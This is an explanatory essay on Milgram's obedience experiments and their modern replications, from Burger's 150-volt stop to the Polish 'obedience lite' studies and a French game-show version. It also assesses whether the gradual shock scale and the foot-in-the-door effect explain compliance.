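Milgram thought the experiment depended on participants believing the shocks were real, because otherwise they would face no conflict of conscience. Russell thinks uncertainty was enough, based on a moral argument he and Gregory made in 2021. Participants who continued because they suspected the shocks were fake were still risking another man's safety, since they could have been wrong. The cautious course was to stop, and some sceptics did. Russell reports that one of them decided "plant or not" that he was not going to take a chance on the learner getting hurt. In the condition with friends and relatives, one man told the experimenter he didn't believe it. When the experimenter asked why he didn't just finish the experiment, he answered that he couldn't take that chance.

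This is a good argument about blame, but a weaker defence of the percentages, because it changes what they measure. The 65% becomes the share of people who would accept some risk of hurting a stranger, and how alarming that is depends on how large they thought the risk was. Someone who continues despite thinking there is an even chance that the screams are real is behaving terribly, but someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand is taking the kind of risk most people take when they drive to work. Milgram's five statements are too coarse to separate these cases, although the 139 people who chose the first one can't use doubt as an excuse.

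Uncertainty could also account for the distress. *Stanley Milgram’s Obedience to Authority “Relationship” Condition* quotes the psychologist Don Mixon, who thought that participants suffered because they couldn't be certain whether they were doing serious harm. What they saw and heard indicated that they were, but everything they knew about universities and scientists indicated that they were not. If he is right, the trembling and nervous laughter show only that participants weren't confident the shocks were fake, not that they believed the shocks were real. That still counts against the view that most of them saw through the hoax.

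### Knowing it is fake, and knowing it is real

Slater's 2006 virtual-reality study avoided the dispute over what participants believed, because all 34 knew that the learner was a computer-generated woman and that nobody would receive a shock. Those who could see and hear her still showed signs of stress in their heart rate and skin conductance, as if the situation were to some degree real. Niemi and colleagues asked why people would be upset over fake shocks, but Slater's study shows that people can be upset even when they know the shocks are fake.

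All 11 of Slater's participants who only exchanged text with the learner gave all 20 shocks, as did 17 of the 23 who saw and heard her. Since there was no victim, this isn't evidence that people will do harm, but it gives a rough idea of what people do when they don't believe the shocks are real. The 17 in 23 is close to the 11 in 16 among Milgram's participants who had been certain the shocks were fake. The other six of Slater's 23 quit an unpleasant task that they knew was harmless, so quitting in Milgram's laboratory doesn't prove that a participant believed the shocks were real.

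In a later version, *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018) studied how participants read out the answer options. People in the simulation emphasized the correct word more than a control group did, as though to help the virtual learner avoid the next shock. Milgram had described some of his own participants trying to help in similar ways. Such help doesn't by itself show that a participant believed the victim was real, because people in the simulation helped a learner they knew did not exist.

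Charles Sheridan and Richard King used real shocks in *Obedience to Authority with an Authentic Victim* (1972). They asked 26 students to train a puppy and to shock it for each mistake, on a scale that appeared to rise as Milgram's had. The shocks were much weaker than labeled, but the students could see the puppy react, first by flexing its feet and finally by howling. Some students wept. Twenty of the 26 went to the end of the scale, all 13 women and 7 of the 13 men.

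With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 89%, so the study can't show whether certainty about the victim's pain raises obedience or lowers it a little. It does rule out the idea that high obedience depends on people suspecting that the victim is an actor. But the victim was a puppy rather than a person, and a student in 1972 would have known that scientists routinely gave animals electric shocks. Trust in the experimenter could also still explain the obedience, since the students could see that the puppy was suffering and still assume that nobody would let them kill it. The study also didn't compare gradual with abrupt escalation.

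In an undated note that Russell found in the archive, Milgram imagined a version of the experiment in which a person would receive real shocks. He would offer volunteers $100 to sit in the chair and take up to 450 volts, after telling them exactly what to expect and that they could try anything to have the experiment stopped. He guessed that the results would hardly change. He may have been right, but the volunteer's consent would have given participants a reason to continue that the original learner had not given them.

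## Do later experiments reproduce Milgram's obedience rates?

Milgram never ran the version with the paid volunteer, and ethics boards today would not approve the versions he did run. The American Psychological Association now requires researchers to tell participants beforehand that they can withdraw, and to respect that wish, which Milgram's prods were meant to overrule. The psychologist Arthur Miller, in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)*, lists earlier replications with rates comparable to Milgram's, but most are decades old, and he describes research on obedient behavior in the years before 2009 as virtually nonexistent. Since then, researchers have worked around the rules mainly by stopping the experiment early, so their rates measure something slightly different from Milgram's. Most summaries understate how much this difference matters.

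### Burger stops at 150 volts

Jerry Burger of Santa Clara University ran the study that restarted research in this area. NPR reported that ABC's programme Primetime had asked him to do it and offered to film it. Elms (2009), Milgram's former research assistant, described it as the first published attempt at a close replication in the United States in several decades, but questioned how far it replicated Milgram's experiment.

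Burger used Milgram's heart-condition script, the same four prods, and a visible panel of 30 switches running up to 450 volts. After the learner demanded to be released at 150 volts, the experimenter waited to see whether the participant would go on to the next question, then ended the session before anyone could give a stronger shock. Burger counted participants as obedient if they were ready to continue after hearing the demand.

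Burger had 70 participants, 40 in this basic version and 30 in a second version described below. He screened volunteers in two steps, first asking about their health and their reactions to stress, then having a clinical psychologist interview those who remained. He also turned away people who knew about Milgram's work. By Miller's account, Burger excluded well over half of the volunteers.

In Burger's basic version, 28 of 40 participants (70%) were willing to go on, compared with 33 of 40 (82.5%) at the same point in Milgram's version. Burger wrote that he was "as confident as a psychology researcher can ever be" that the two were comparable, and reported that people today obey at about the same rate as 45 years earlier. The results fit that conclusion, but they also fit a real decline. With 40 people in each group, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31 percentage points lower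 than in Milgram's day to 6 points higher.

Miller doubts that Burger's results should be compared with Milgram's. Burger's screening removed the people most likely to become upset, and Milgram regarded his participants' distress as a major finding, on a par with the obedience rate. Burger published no data on how his participants felt, though in a later note for the Association for Psychological Science he said that they had been enthusiastic and that, more than a year afterwards, he had seen no sign that anyone was harmed. Nearly all of them agreed to appear on television, which suggests that few found it hard to admit what they had done. People who had continued to 450 volts after the learner fell silent would probably have been less willing.

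Miller also points to a contradiction in the instructions. Burger repeatedly told people that they could leave and keep their $50, but in the fourth prod his experimenter told the hesitant ones that they had no other choice. Nobody knows which message they took seriously. If they remembered the first, the 70% is impressive, because Milgram's participants had no such reminder. But the repeated assurances could also have convinced participants that the people in charge were careful, and those who trusted them may have worried less about the learner.

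### From 150 volts to 450

The early stop matters less if behavior up to that point predicts the final obedience rate, and some evidence suggests it does. In 2008, the psychologist Dominic Packer pooled eight of Milgram's variations. Of the participants who refused at some point, 36.9% did so at 150 volts, while the next most common point, 315 volts, accounted for 10.6%. Variations with lower obedience also had more people quitting at 150 volts, a relationship Packer found at no other voltage. Refusal was not associated with the learner's growing expressions of pain. Packer thinks defiant participants believed the learner's right to end the experiment outranked the experimenter's orders.

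The extrapolation itself is simple. In Milgram's heart-condition version, 33 people went past 150 volts and 26 of them reached 450, which is 79%. Apply that share to Burger's 28 and the result is 22 people out of 40. In percentages:

0.70 × 0.79 ≈ 0.55

So about 55% of Burger's participants would have finished, against 65% of Milgram's. This is the best single estimate available, but it is imprecise. The 79% comes from 33 men and the 70% from 40 people, and with samples that small, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 70%.

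Besides sampling error, the estimate has a source of uncertainty that can't be calculated. It assumes that Burger's participants would have responded to the later shocks as Milgram's did, but the procedures differed in ways that could bias the estimate in either direction. Milgram's experimenter sometimes went well beyond the script to keep people going. If Burger's had kept to four prods up to 450 volts, with participants who knew they could leave, some of those 22 would probably have quit. The repeated offers to let people leave could also make the estimate too low, because anyone inclined to accept would already have left by 150 volts, and the remaining participants would be more compliant than Milgram's 33.

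The screening's effect on the obedience rate is also unknown, but it may be smaller than it seems. Excluding anxious people would inflate the rate if calm people obey more. However, Miller himself notes that strong distress did not predict disobedience among Milgram's participants, many of whom trembled and carried on. This suggests that the screening would have affected how much distress participants showed more than how many obeyed.

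Finally, Burger's method stopped at 150 volts, so it can miss changes in how people behave at higher voltages. In Milgram's comparison group, 14 of the 40 men defied the experimenter, seven of them at 150 volts or earlier and seven later. If people today were as obedient as Milgram's participants through the first ten switches but much quicker to quit once the learner screamed, Burger would have gotten the same result.

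Miller calls Burger's reasoning about the 150-volt point convincing, but says that a direct comparison between the two sets of findings is "ill advised and unnecessary". The extrapolation is a direct comparison, so he can't fully endorse both. Perhaps the most charitable reading is that the 150-volt stop is useful for comparing groups within one new study, where everyone gets the same screening and reminders, but not for judging whether people have changed since 1961. Packer's result also better supports the first use, since it is about differences between variations.

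### The refusal that made little difference

Burger had 30 participants first watch another supposed volunteer, really an actor, refuse to go on. He expected that people torn between the experimenter and the learner would follow the actor's example. But 19 of the 30 (63%) were still willing to go past 150 volts, and the difference from the 70% who were willing without seeing a refusal could easily be due to chance.

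Burger's experiment with a rebelling teacher appears not to reproduce one of Milgram's largest effects, but Miller lists changes that make the two experiments hard to compare. Only 4 of Milgram's 40 participants continued to the highest shock after two fellow teachers had rebelled. Burger used one rebel instead of two, the refusal was less dramatic, and it came before the participant had given any shocks. Milgram's first rebel left at 150 volts, a third of the way up the panel, and the second left after that. Burger's experiment was over when Milgram's rebellion had only begun, so it couldn't have reproduced the original effect even with the same actors.

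Miller also wonders whether participants felt torn at all. If ten mild shocks and one shout cause little conflict, participants don't need the way out that someone else's refusal offers. Burger interpreted the result as showing the power of the situation. Miller fairly replies that Burger could have said the same if the rebel had halved the obedience rate.

### Ten switches in Poland

Tomasz Grzyb and Dariusz Doliński of SWPS University in Wrocław have produced the largest body of recent laboratory work. They used Burger's shortened procedure, often called "obedience lite", but for ethical reasons they dropped the learner's demand to be released, which affects every rate they report. They based their sessions on Milgram's first version in which participants hear the learner's voice, where the learner has no heart condition. Each session ends when the participant presses the tenth switch,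 marked 150 volts.

In Burger's study, a person who gives the 150-volt shock, hears the learner ask to leave and then refuses to continue counts as defiant. In Wrocław, the same person would count as fully obedient and would never hear the request. Packer found that Milgram's participants quit most often in response to that request, so the design alone would lead us to expect a higher obedience rate in Poland than in California.

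Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues (2017), in *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, tested 40 men and 40 women, and 90% pressed all ten switches, a result they described as similar to the original studies. Participants signed a form saying they could stop at any moment, a right that Milgram never explicitly stated, according to Quartz's *Researchers have replicated a notorious social experiment*. Three times as many people refused when the learner was a woman, but only about eight people refused in total, so the split was something like six to two. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) reported the researchers' warning that the sample was too small for strong conclusions.

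*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) describes a later experiment that illustrates the procedure clearly. An actor of about 50 played a psychology professor. The learner had to memorise eight pairs of syllables, and after his first mistake the professor told the participant to press the first switch. The learner made ten mistakes in all. He grunted at the first three shocks and cried out with increasing intensity at the rest. Participants had felt a sample shock of 45 volts, as in Milgram's laboratory. The researchers excluded social science students and graduates, people who knew about psychological experiments, and people who seemed likely to cope badly with stress. They told everyone else at least three times that they could leave.

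The researchers reasoned that Milgram's "teacher" was really an examiner, because he never taught the learner anything and so was not responsible for the learner's errors. They therefore had 40 of their 80 participants spend about eight minutes teaching the learner the syllables before testing him, while the other 40 only tested him. Of those who only tested him, 36 (90%) pressed all ten switches, compared with 31 (77.5%) of those who taught him first.

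That difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The odds of refusing were 2.6 times as high for teachers, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 9.3 times. The researchers argue that an odds ratio of this size suggests a real effect, but their own Bayesian analysis of the same outcome favoured no difference by about seven to one. Better evidence is that the teachers needed significantly more prods (a median of 0.5 against 0, p = 0.025). But this is too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that a few minutes of teaching "tremendously influenced" what people did.

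The median of 0 also means that at least half of the examiners went through all the shocks, or stopped, without the experimenter urging them once. However, Grzyb said in IBTimes UK's *Would you unwillingly deliver a painful electric shock to another person* that the vast majority of participants in the 2017 study had said during the session that they wanted to stop. The samples may have differed, or the researchers may have applied different standards for what counted as hesitation. Either way, it is hard to know how much pressure these rates reflect.

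Two other experiments from the group varied the authority's sex. In *Authority Knows No Gender* (Grzyb, Doliński and Cantarero, 2025), either a man or a woman played the professor for 80 participants. Of those participants, 88% complied with the woman and 90% with the man, a difference of one person out of 40. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) explains that the researchers worried the laboratory study might hide subtler effects because so few people rebelled, so they added an online experiment in which 793 people imagined being in the situation. The professor's sex made no difference there either. Imagined obedience is weak evidence, though, as the Yale students' guesses about Milgram's experiment showed.

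In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Dolinski and colleagues (2025) changed the experiment's location and stated purpose. Neither change significantly affected obedience, which stayed close to the level Milgram had reported. People complied as readily when they thought they were helping with a commercial marketing test as when they thought they were helping with science. Grzyb and Dolinski cite this as evidence against engaged followership. FORRT's entry for Milgram's 1963 article marks this experiment as a successful replication. The entry lists only two replications, the earliest from 2018, so it leaves out both Burger's study and the 2017 Polish study.

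Across the three Polish experiments with 80 laboratory participants each, about 210 of 240 people (87.5%) pressed the tenth switch. The rate is remarkably steady, but it comes from one group of researchers using one procedure, so any feature of the procedure that makes compliance easy is present every time. The high rate also weakens the null findings. When only four or five people out of 40 refuse, two or three more might refuse a somewhat less respected authority figure, and no study of this size could distinguish that from chance. The plausible range for the difference between the male and female professors runs from about 11 percentage points in one direction to 16 in the other.

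### A game show to the end of the scale

One modern team did run the shock scale to its end. Beauvois, Courbet and Oberlé (2012), in *The prescriptive power of the television host*, moved Milgram's experiment to a Paris television studio. Contestants who thought they were in the pilot of a new game show punished another player's mistakes with shocks that rose to 460 volts, while a host urged them on in front of an audience. A company recruited 80 people from a consumer database and paid them €40 each. According to Psychology Rocks' *Begue et al (2014)*, the researchers dropped four who knew of Milgram's work and did not admit people who had health conditions or took medication.

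The reported obedience rate was 81%, higher than in any version of Milgram's experiment where participants themselves pressed the switch on a protesting stranger. Beauvois wrote on a French forum that he had expected high obedience because the show reproduced a Milgram condition with a rate of 62.5% (translated in Global Voices' *France*, 2010). He took part partly out of curiosity and partly because the experiment was to feature in a documentary about the abuses of television networks.

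Press figures for the French study are inconsistent. Hot Air's *New French game show* (2010) quotes a news report in which 81% continued to the end and 16 of the 80 refused, but 16 refusals out of 80 would leave 80%. The 81% can't be a share of the 76 people who remained after exclusions either, because no whole number of people gives it. The figure probably comes from the main version of the show, with the rest of the sample in other versions. In one of those, described in The Independent's *The electrifying power of game show hosts*, the host left the stage, and only 28% continued. Milgram's rate when his experimenter left the room was 22.5%, so the French study reproduced both the high obedience rate and the drop when the authority leaves.

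This is the best evidence that people in the twenty-first century will continue to the final shock, but it isn't a strict replication of the Yale experiment. A studio audience and a host put different pressures on people than a technician in a gray coat does. Contestants could also reason that a television channel would hardly broadcast a killing, so the old question of whether participants believed the shocks were real applies here too. In one version, a production assistant rushed on stage and shouted that the game was immoral and had to stop, but contestants carried on. Some may have thought, correctly, that the assistant was part of the show.

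### Low rates, and what they have in common

Not all repeats found high obedience. Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann reported in 1974 that 28% of Australian students who pressed the switch themselves went to the end of the scale, compared with 54% of those who only passed on the orders. Milgram had also found more obedience when somebody else pressed the switch, but his rates were higher. Nobody knows whether the Australian rates were lower because of the country, the use of students, or the manner of the person giving the orders.

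*Shock Treatment* avoided the ethical problem in a different way, by having actors play characters who go through Milgram's situation. They both resisted and complied, and the researchers argue that the actors' response depended on whether they identified more with the experimenter or the learner. This is relevant to why people obey, but actors in character can't provide an obedience rate comparable to Milgram's 65%.

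Miller also notes that in 16 of Milgram's variations with explicit orders and a protesting victim, 324 of 540 participants (60%) defied the experimenter at some point. A modern study that found 40% obedience would match this overall rate, though journalists would probably report it as a refutation.

The table sets the main modern studies beside Milgram's heart-condition version, the source of Burger's comparison.

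| Study | Closeness to the original | Stopping point | Exclusions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milgram, heart-condition version | The original | 450 volts | No screening for stress | 82.5% went past 150 volts, 65% reached 450 |
| Burger, basic version | Same script and prods; weaker sample shock; reminders that people could leave | After the learner's demand for release at 150 volts | Well over half of volunteers, for vulnerability to stress or knowledge of Milgram | 70% willing to go on (28 of 40) |
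| Burger, with a refusing actor | As above, with one rebel at the start | As above | As above | 63% willing to go on (19 of 30) |
| Polish experiments with published rates (Doliński and colleagues; Grzyb and Dolinski; Grzyb and colleagues) | Milgram's first version with a voice; no demand for release | Pressing the tenth switch | In the teaching experiment: poor health, low tolerance of stress, social science background | 87.5% pressed it (about 210 of 240) |
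| Beauvois and colleagues, host present | New setting, host and audience | 460 volts | Health conditions, medication, knowledge of Milgram | 81% reached the end |
| Beauvois and colleagues, host absent | As above | 460 volts | As above | 28% continued |

### The part of the scale that ethics rules close off

Taken by themselves, the shortened experiments are fairly solid evidence of early compliance. In two countries, most people who have agreed to take part in a study will give a stranger ten rising shocks when an experimenter asks them to, even after hearing that they are free to leave. In Burger's experiment, about two thirds were still willing to continue after the stranger had asked to be released. Researchers have known for sixty years that people comply in this setup, with its protesting learner and prodding experimenter, and people still do.

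Later experiments provide less evidence about the remaining twenty switches. Milgram's 65% in the heart-condition version counts the people who continued through the learner's screams and then his silence. Current rules prevent university researchers from asking participants to do this. The French game show did ask them to, but it changed too much else to serve as a substitute. The 55% derived from Burger's study is an estimate of how many would continue to the end, and it relies on Milgram's own data for the part Burger didn't test.

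Miller suggests that early obedience may be a different kind of behavior. At low voltages, a person might simply agree to do what the experimenter says, without much conflict. The changes people are supposed to go through as the shocks increase, such as excusing each shock to justify the last, may not have started by the tenth switch. Miller sees an advantage in this, since researchers could study willingness to comply without the complications of stress. For studying incremental wrongdoing, it is mostly a drawback, because a person who slides into serious harm does so after the point where these experiments stop.

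## Does a series of small requests make people comply with a large one?

In 1981 the psychologist Stephen Gilbert argued that the shock machine itself was a cause of the obedience Milgram found. Grzyb and Doliński (2017) explain his reasoning in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*. The participant starts with a switch marked 15 volts. In their 2025 article on teaching, Grzyb and Dolinski describe a shock that weak as a way of letting the learner know by touch that he has made a mistake. A participant who has given 15 volts has little reason to refuse 30, and then 45. At every switch he compares the new shock with the last one, which was only 15 volts weaker, so he never has to consider giving a stranger 450 volts as a single decision.

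Gilbert's argument has two parts that need different evidence. The first is that the shocks increase in such small steps that participants never have a clear reason to stop, because anyone who refuses to give 165 volts has to explain why 150 was all right. The second is that giving small shocks makes participants readier to give large ones. Here Gilbert drew on the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone makes a small request first to improve the chances of a larger one being accepted. Grzyb and Doliński call the shock series a "multiple foot-in-the-door".

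Thirty small steps could raise or lower the obedience rate compared with a single order to give 450 volts. For 65% of participants to finish, only about 1.4% of those still taking part need to quit at each switch (0.986³⁰ ≈ 0.65). When quitting is that rare, no step looks like the place to object, which makes the scale an attractive explanation for obedience. But the steps also give a person thirty chances to quit instead of one. An experiment is needed to find out which effect is larger.

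Grzyb and Doliński also apply Gilbert's reasoning to Nazi Germany. In their account, the regime first encouraged people to paint a Star of David on the window of a Jewish shop, which made it easier to get them to throw a stone through the window and eventually to take part in murder. This example illustrates the idea but doesn't test it. A test would have to show that people who had painted windows were more likely to kill later than people who had not, and even then the difference may exist because the painters hated Jews more from the start.

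### The group that Milgram never ran

Milgram's conditions had no abrupt group, so they can't test Gilbert's argument. The Conversation's *Revisiting Milgram’s shocking obedience experiments* summarises an analysis by Haslam and colleagues, in which the most powerful factor was whether the experimenter directed the teacher to give "constantly rising shock levels". This factor combines the order with the rise, so the finding could easily be mistaken for support for Gilbert. The gap between 49% obedience with the order and 12% without it reflects the order, because participants had the gradual scale in both cases.

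Doliński and Grzyb made the missing comparison in 2016, in *One Serious Shock Versus Gradated Series of Shocks*. They used Burger's shortened procedure, which ends at the tenth switch. The study evidently gave Gilbert no clear support, because a year later Grzyb and Doliński cited it when they wrote that his interpretation "has not been demonstrated empirically yet". This is a weaker claim than saying that small steps make no difference. If 90% of a gradual group press the tenth switch, as they usually do in this laboratory, an experiment with 40 people in each group would probably detect a fall to 65% among people asked for the large shock at once, but would usually miss a fall to 80%. In 2025 Grzyb and Dolinski still listed Gilbert's account among the explanations of obedience.

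The shortened procedure also limits what such a comparison can test. Someone asked to start at 150 volts skips nine switches, while someone asked to start at 450 would skip 29. Gilbert's argument is most needed at the upper end of the scale, but ethics rules prevent researchers from testing it there.

If people keep giving stronger shocks because they think only about the next switch, making them think about where the scale leads should help them stop. Another experiment from the same laboratory bears on this indirectly. Grzyb and Doliński told 20 of their 40 participants that they would later swap places with the learner and be shocked for their own mistakes. Of these 20, 18 pressed all ten switches, compared with 17 of the 20 who expected no swap. The experimenter had to say "Please continue" only four times in total to the 35 people who finished. An unpublished 1976 dissertation from the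 University of Wyoming had found much the same with 96 students. Seven of the 48 who expected to swap refused to continue, compared with 11 of the 48 who did not.

Grzyb and Doliński designed their experiment to test fear of revenge, and they concede that some participants may have planned to withdraw before their own turn in the chair. The groups were also too small to detect anything but a large effect. Most people went through the switches easily, which fits Gilbert's idea that the sequence has no obvious place to stop. It fits equally well with the possibility that they would have pressed the tenth switch if asked for it first.

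### Where people stopped

In Milgram's baseline condition, nobody refused until the learner pounded on the wall. At that switch 12.5% of the men quit, about nine times the 1.4% expected if they had quit at the same rate at every switch. The rate then fell, and nobody quit near the end. If people slid into compliance without noticing, refusals should be scattered along the scale instead.

When participants could hear the learner's voice, refusals clustered instead at 150 volts. Packer's *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* found this in all eight experiments it pooled. Refusals at that switch were about eleven times as common as they would have been if spread evenly over the thirty switches.

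The shock machine was the same in both conditions, and the increase from 135 to 150 volts was no bigger than any other. All 40 men in the baseline condition made that increase, because the learner was silent. In the other condition, the learner asked from behind the wall to be let out, and some participants refused to continue. Refusals followed what the learner did, at least when he did something that a participant could treat as a reason to stop. Packer found that disobedience was unrelated to the learner's rising cries of pain, which, unlike a demand to be released, increased gradually as the shocks did.

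This is evidence against the idea of an imperceptible slide, but only partly against Gilbert's account. People who quit at the tenth switch because the learner wants to leave have noticed what is going on. But Gilbert claims that people continue up the scale when no step gives them a clear reason to stop, and the long stretches without refusals fit that claim. The small steps could help explain why people get as far as 150 volts, but they don't explain why most people continue after the learner demands to leave, since that demand gives them a clear reason to stop.

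In Milgram's heart-condition version, 26 of the 33 people who passed the 150-volt point finished. Ignoring the learner's demand to be let out may have committed them to continuing, so that later protests affected them less than they would have affected a newcomer. Or most of the people who were going to refuse on moral grounds may have done so at that point, leaving the more compliant, in which case the earlier shocks needn't have changed anyone. The same two explanations could account for the falling rate of refusals in the baseline condition. Telling them apart would require a comparison with newcomers who knew as much about the learner.

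Most refusals, 63%, came at switches outside the cluster at 150 volts. In *Shock Treatment*, the restaging with 14 actors, everyone went to at least 195 volts. If the actors had quit at the rate of Milgram's heart-condition participants, 17.5% of whom had stopped by 150 volts, the chance of all 14 passing that point would be about one in 15. That is unlikely but not decisive, especially since the actors were playing characters. In the experiment on expected revenge, the session ended before the learner could demand release. The five refusals there came at the fourth, seventh and eighth switches rather than the tenth (150 volts), but five are too few to establish a pattern.

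### Foot in the door

The other part of Gilbert's argument is that doing something small makes people more willing to do something bigger. Psychologists have tested this many times outside Milgram's shock experiments. Unlike his, these studies include a comparison group that gets the large request with no small one before it.

*Techniques of Social Influence* (Dolinski, 2016) describes the original 1966 experiments by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser. In one, a caller asked housewives to let several men into their homes to list all their household products, and 22% agreed. Among women who had answered a few questions about soap by telephone a few days earlier, 53% agreed. Freedman and Fraser also tested whether familiarity with the caller was enough on its own. The visit was accepted by 33% of women who had agreed to answer the questions but never had to, and by 28% of women who had only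 heard about the organisation. Neither figure was significantly above 22%.

In the better-known experiment, a stranger asked homeowners to put a large billboard about careful driving in their front yards. Of those who got only this request, 4 of 24 (17%) agreed. Two weeks earlier, a different person had asked another group to display a small sign about safe driving, and 19 of 25 (76%) in that group agreed to the billboard. When the small request was to sign a petition instead, or was about keeping California beautiful, or both, between 47% and 48% agreed. The 59-point gap between the first two groups is very large for an experiment of this kind, but with groups this small the true gap could be anywhere from about 37 to 82 percentage points.

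A writer for Macmillan Learning noticed that Freedman and Fraser counted people in the billboard experiment whether or not they had agreed to the small request. This makes the comparison fairer. Dolinski notes that people who refuse the small request nearly always refuse the large one too, so a group made up only of people who had said yes would be unusually agreeable. Any study that follows wrongdoers from small acts to large ones has the same selection problem, because people who commit the small acts may have been more willing to commit the large ones all along.

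### How large is the effect?

Freedman and Fraser's result is a poor guide to the usual size of the effect. Gamian-Wilk and Doliński's direct replication, *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, describes the effect sizes in the meta-analyses as low and reports that nobody has since obtained an effect as large as the original. The billboard result is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.59 between getting the small request about a safe-driving sign and agreeing to the large one. A correlation of 0.1 is conventionally considered small and corresponds to roughly 55% agreement instead of 45%.

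Gamian-Wilk and Doliński repeated the original study in Poland and Ukraine, in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and compliance fell over time. The difference between these neighbouring countries suggests that the technique doesn't work everywhere, though it may be partly due to chance. Perhaps people who get more requests from salesmen and charities become wary of them, but that is a guess.

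Several meta-analyses, including Beaman and colleagues (1983), Dillard and colleagues (1984) and Burger (1999), have examined what strengthens the effect. Dolinski reports from this literature that the effect appears whether the same person or a different one makes the second request, and that neither the delay nor the difficulty of the first request matters much. The finding about difficulty fits poorly with Gilbert's argument. If compliance depends on each request being only slightly larger than the last, one would expect a first request close in size to the second to work better than a trivial one. However, most of these experiments have only two steps, and a series of thirty might behave differently. Grzyb and Doliński call repeated use of the technique highly effective, but the two studies they cite date from 1976 and 1981, and neither involved anything like the shock machine.

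### When the effect disappears or reverses

The standard explanation of foot-in-the-door is the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory. In this theory, people often infer their own attitudes from their behavior, just as they infer other people's. Someone who has put up a safe-driving sign and sees no outside reason for having done so concludes that he is the sort of person who supports good causes. He is then more likely to agree to the billboard because it fits that view of himself.

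If this is right, giving people an outside reason for the first act should spoil the effect. Miron Zuckerman and colleagues tested this in 1979 by telephoning people to ask for a five-minute discussion of pedestrian safety, promising half of them $1.50. Two days later a different caller asked for a 25-minute interview. Of people who had not had the first call, 45% agreed, compared with 64.3% of those who had taken part unpaid and 33.3% of those who had been paid. Payment removed the effect and seems to have reversed it, but the reversal is less well established, because reliably detecting a twelve-point drop takes about 270 people in each group and few experiments of this kind are that large. Dolinski says that meta-analyses confirm that rewards weaken the technique.

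A good reason for doing the first favor can weaken its effect on later helping, just as money can. In 1975 Seymour Uranowitz asked women in supermarkets to watch his shopping bag while he looked for something. He told some that he had lost a dollar bill and others that he had lost his wallet. Shortly afterwards a different person dropped a parcel in front of them. Of the women who had helped over the dollar, 80% told that person about the parcel, compared with 45% of those who had helped over the wallet and 35% of those who had not been asked to help.

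Milgram's participants had strong outside reasons to give shocks, since they had agreed to take part for pay and an experimenter in the room was telling them to continue. A man who asked himself why he had just given 60 volts could answer that he had been told to. On Bem's theory, this answer should keep him from concluding that he is someone who gives shocks, so the earlier shocks should do little to prepare him for stronger ones. Freedman and Fraser, by contrast, studied people who complied without pressure. This difference counts against using their results to explain obedience, but it doesn't affect Gilbert's point that the shock scale offers no good place to stop.

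Self-perception may not be the right explanation. In 1995, Donald Gorassini and James Olson measured both self-image and compliance in the same people. After a small favor, some participants saw themselves as more altruistic and some became more willing to agree to a larger request, but these were different people. Dolinski also points out that in the two weeks between the request for a small sign and the request for a billboard, people hear dozens of other requests and refuse many of them. It is unclear why one small favor should shape their self-image more than all those refusals. He still thinks self-perception is the best explanation available. Milgram's experiments had no such gap, since each shock followed the last within a minute or so, and some quicker process might be at work there.

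### Harmless requests and harmful ones

Nearly all the requests in this literature are harmless, and most are for a worthy cause. Researchers asked people to wear a sticker for a cancer campaign before asking them to donate, or to sign a petition for a disabled people's club before asking them for money. Others asked people to address envelopes for an environmental group and then to help build a hiking trail. In one of Dolinski's own experiments, a man asked passers-by the way to a street that didn't exist, and a woman further on then asked them to watch her heavy bag. Of those who had tried to help the man, 58% agreed, compared with 34% of the others. The closest thing to an unwelcome request in his review is a telephone survey in which more people answered questions about subjects such as income and pornography if the interviewer had first asked them milder personal questions. The experiments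 on cheating and bribery discussed later come closer to wrongdoing.

The effect may not carry over to hurting someone. A person who gives to charity after wearing a sticker only has to become more helpful. Someone who presses the fifth switch may come to see himself as a person who helps scientists, which would make the sixth easier to press. But seeing himself as helpful also gives him a reason to help the learner, who from the tenth switch on is asking him to stop.

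## What made Milgram's participants continue?

After hearing the learner ask to be let out, participants had to choose between his request and the experimenter's instructions to continue. The main explanations of obedience differ over why so many sided with the experimenter. Doubt that the shocks were real can't be the whole answer, since more than a third of those who said they had fully believed they were went to the end.

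Milgram offered several explanations in his early publications. Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues recount that he settled on the agentic state as his explanation in his 1974 book, drawing on the philosopher Hannah Arendt's phrase "the banality of evil". Arendt used the phrase about the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, whom she portrayed as a bureaucrat so absorbed in running the trains that he gave no thought to the people on them.

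### The agentic state

Milgram contrasted the agentic state with acting autonomously. He thought people in this state concentrate so hard on doing the job well that they lose sight of the harm. This would explain how people with no wish to hurt anyone could give shock after shock, and why few continued to the end once the experimenter had left the room.

The best modern evidence for the theory comes from Emilie Caspar, a neuroscientist at Ghent University. Her participants give each other real, mildly painful shocks, so the victim is not acting. A beep follows each key press after a fraction of a second, and the participant estimates the delay. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they feel that they caused the result, so the estimates are an indirect measure of the sense of agency. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) reports that participants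 had a weaker sense of agency when they shocked someone on orders than when they were free to choose. Under orders, they also felt less responsible and less guilty, and had less empathy for the victim's pain. This is close to what Milgram described, and an estimate of a delay is harder to turn into an excuse than an explanation given afterwards.

Milgram's own evidence that participants shifted responsibility to the experimenter was weaker. *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm*, published in Lawfare, argues that he had no independent evidence of such a shift, and that his theory can't explain why some people refused in the same situation. He did ask participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering among themselves, the experimenter and the learner. According to Grzyb and Dolinski, those who had refused to finish held themselves mainly responsible, while those who had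 finished blamed the experimenter only slightly more than themselves. If they had handed over responsibility, they should have given him most of it.

Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend the agentic state, reply that participants answered this question after the session, when they had already had time to blame themselves, and may have felt differently at the shock machine. They may be right, but if the answers are unreliable, they aren't evidence for the agentic state either.

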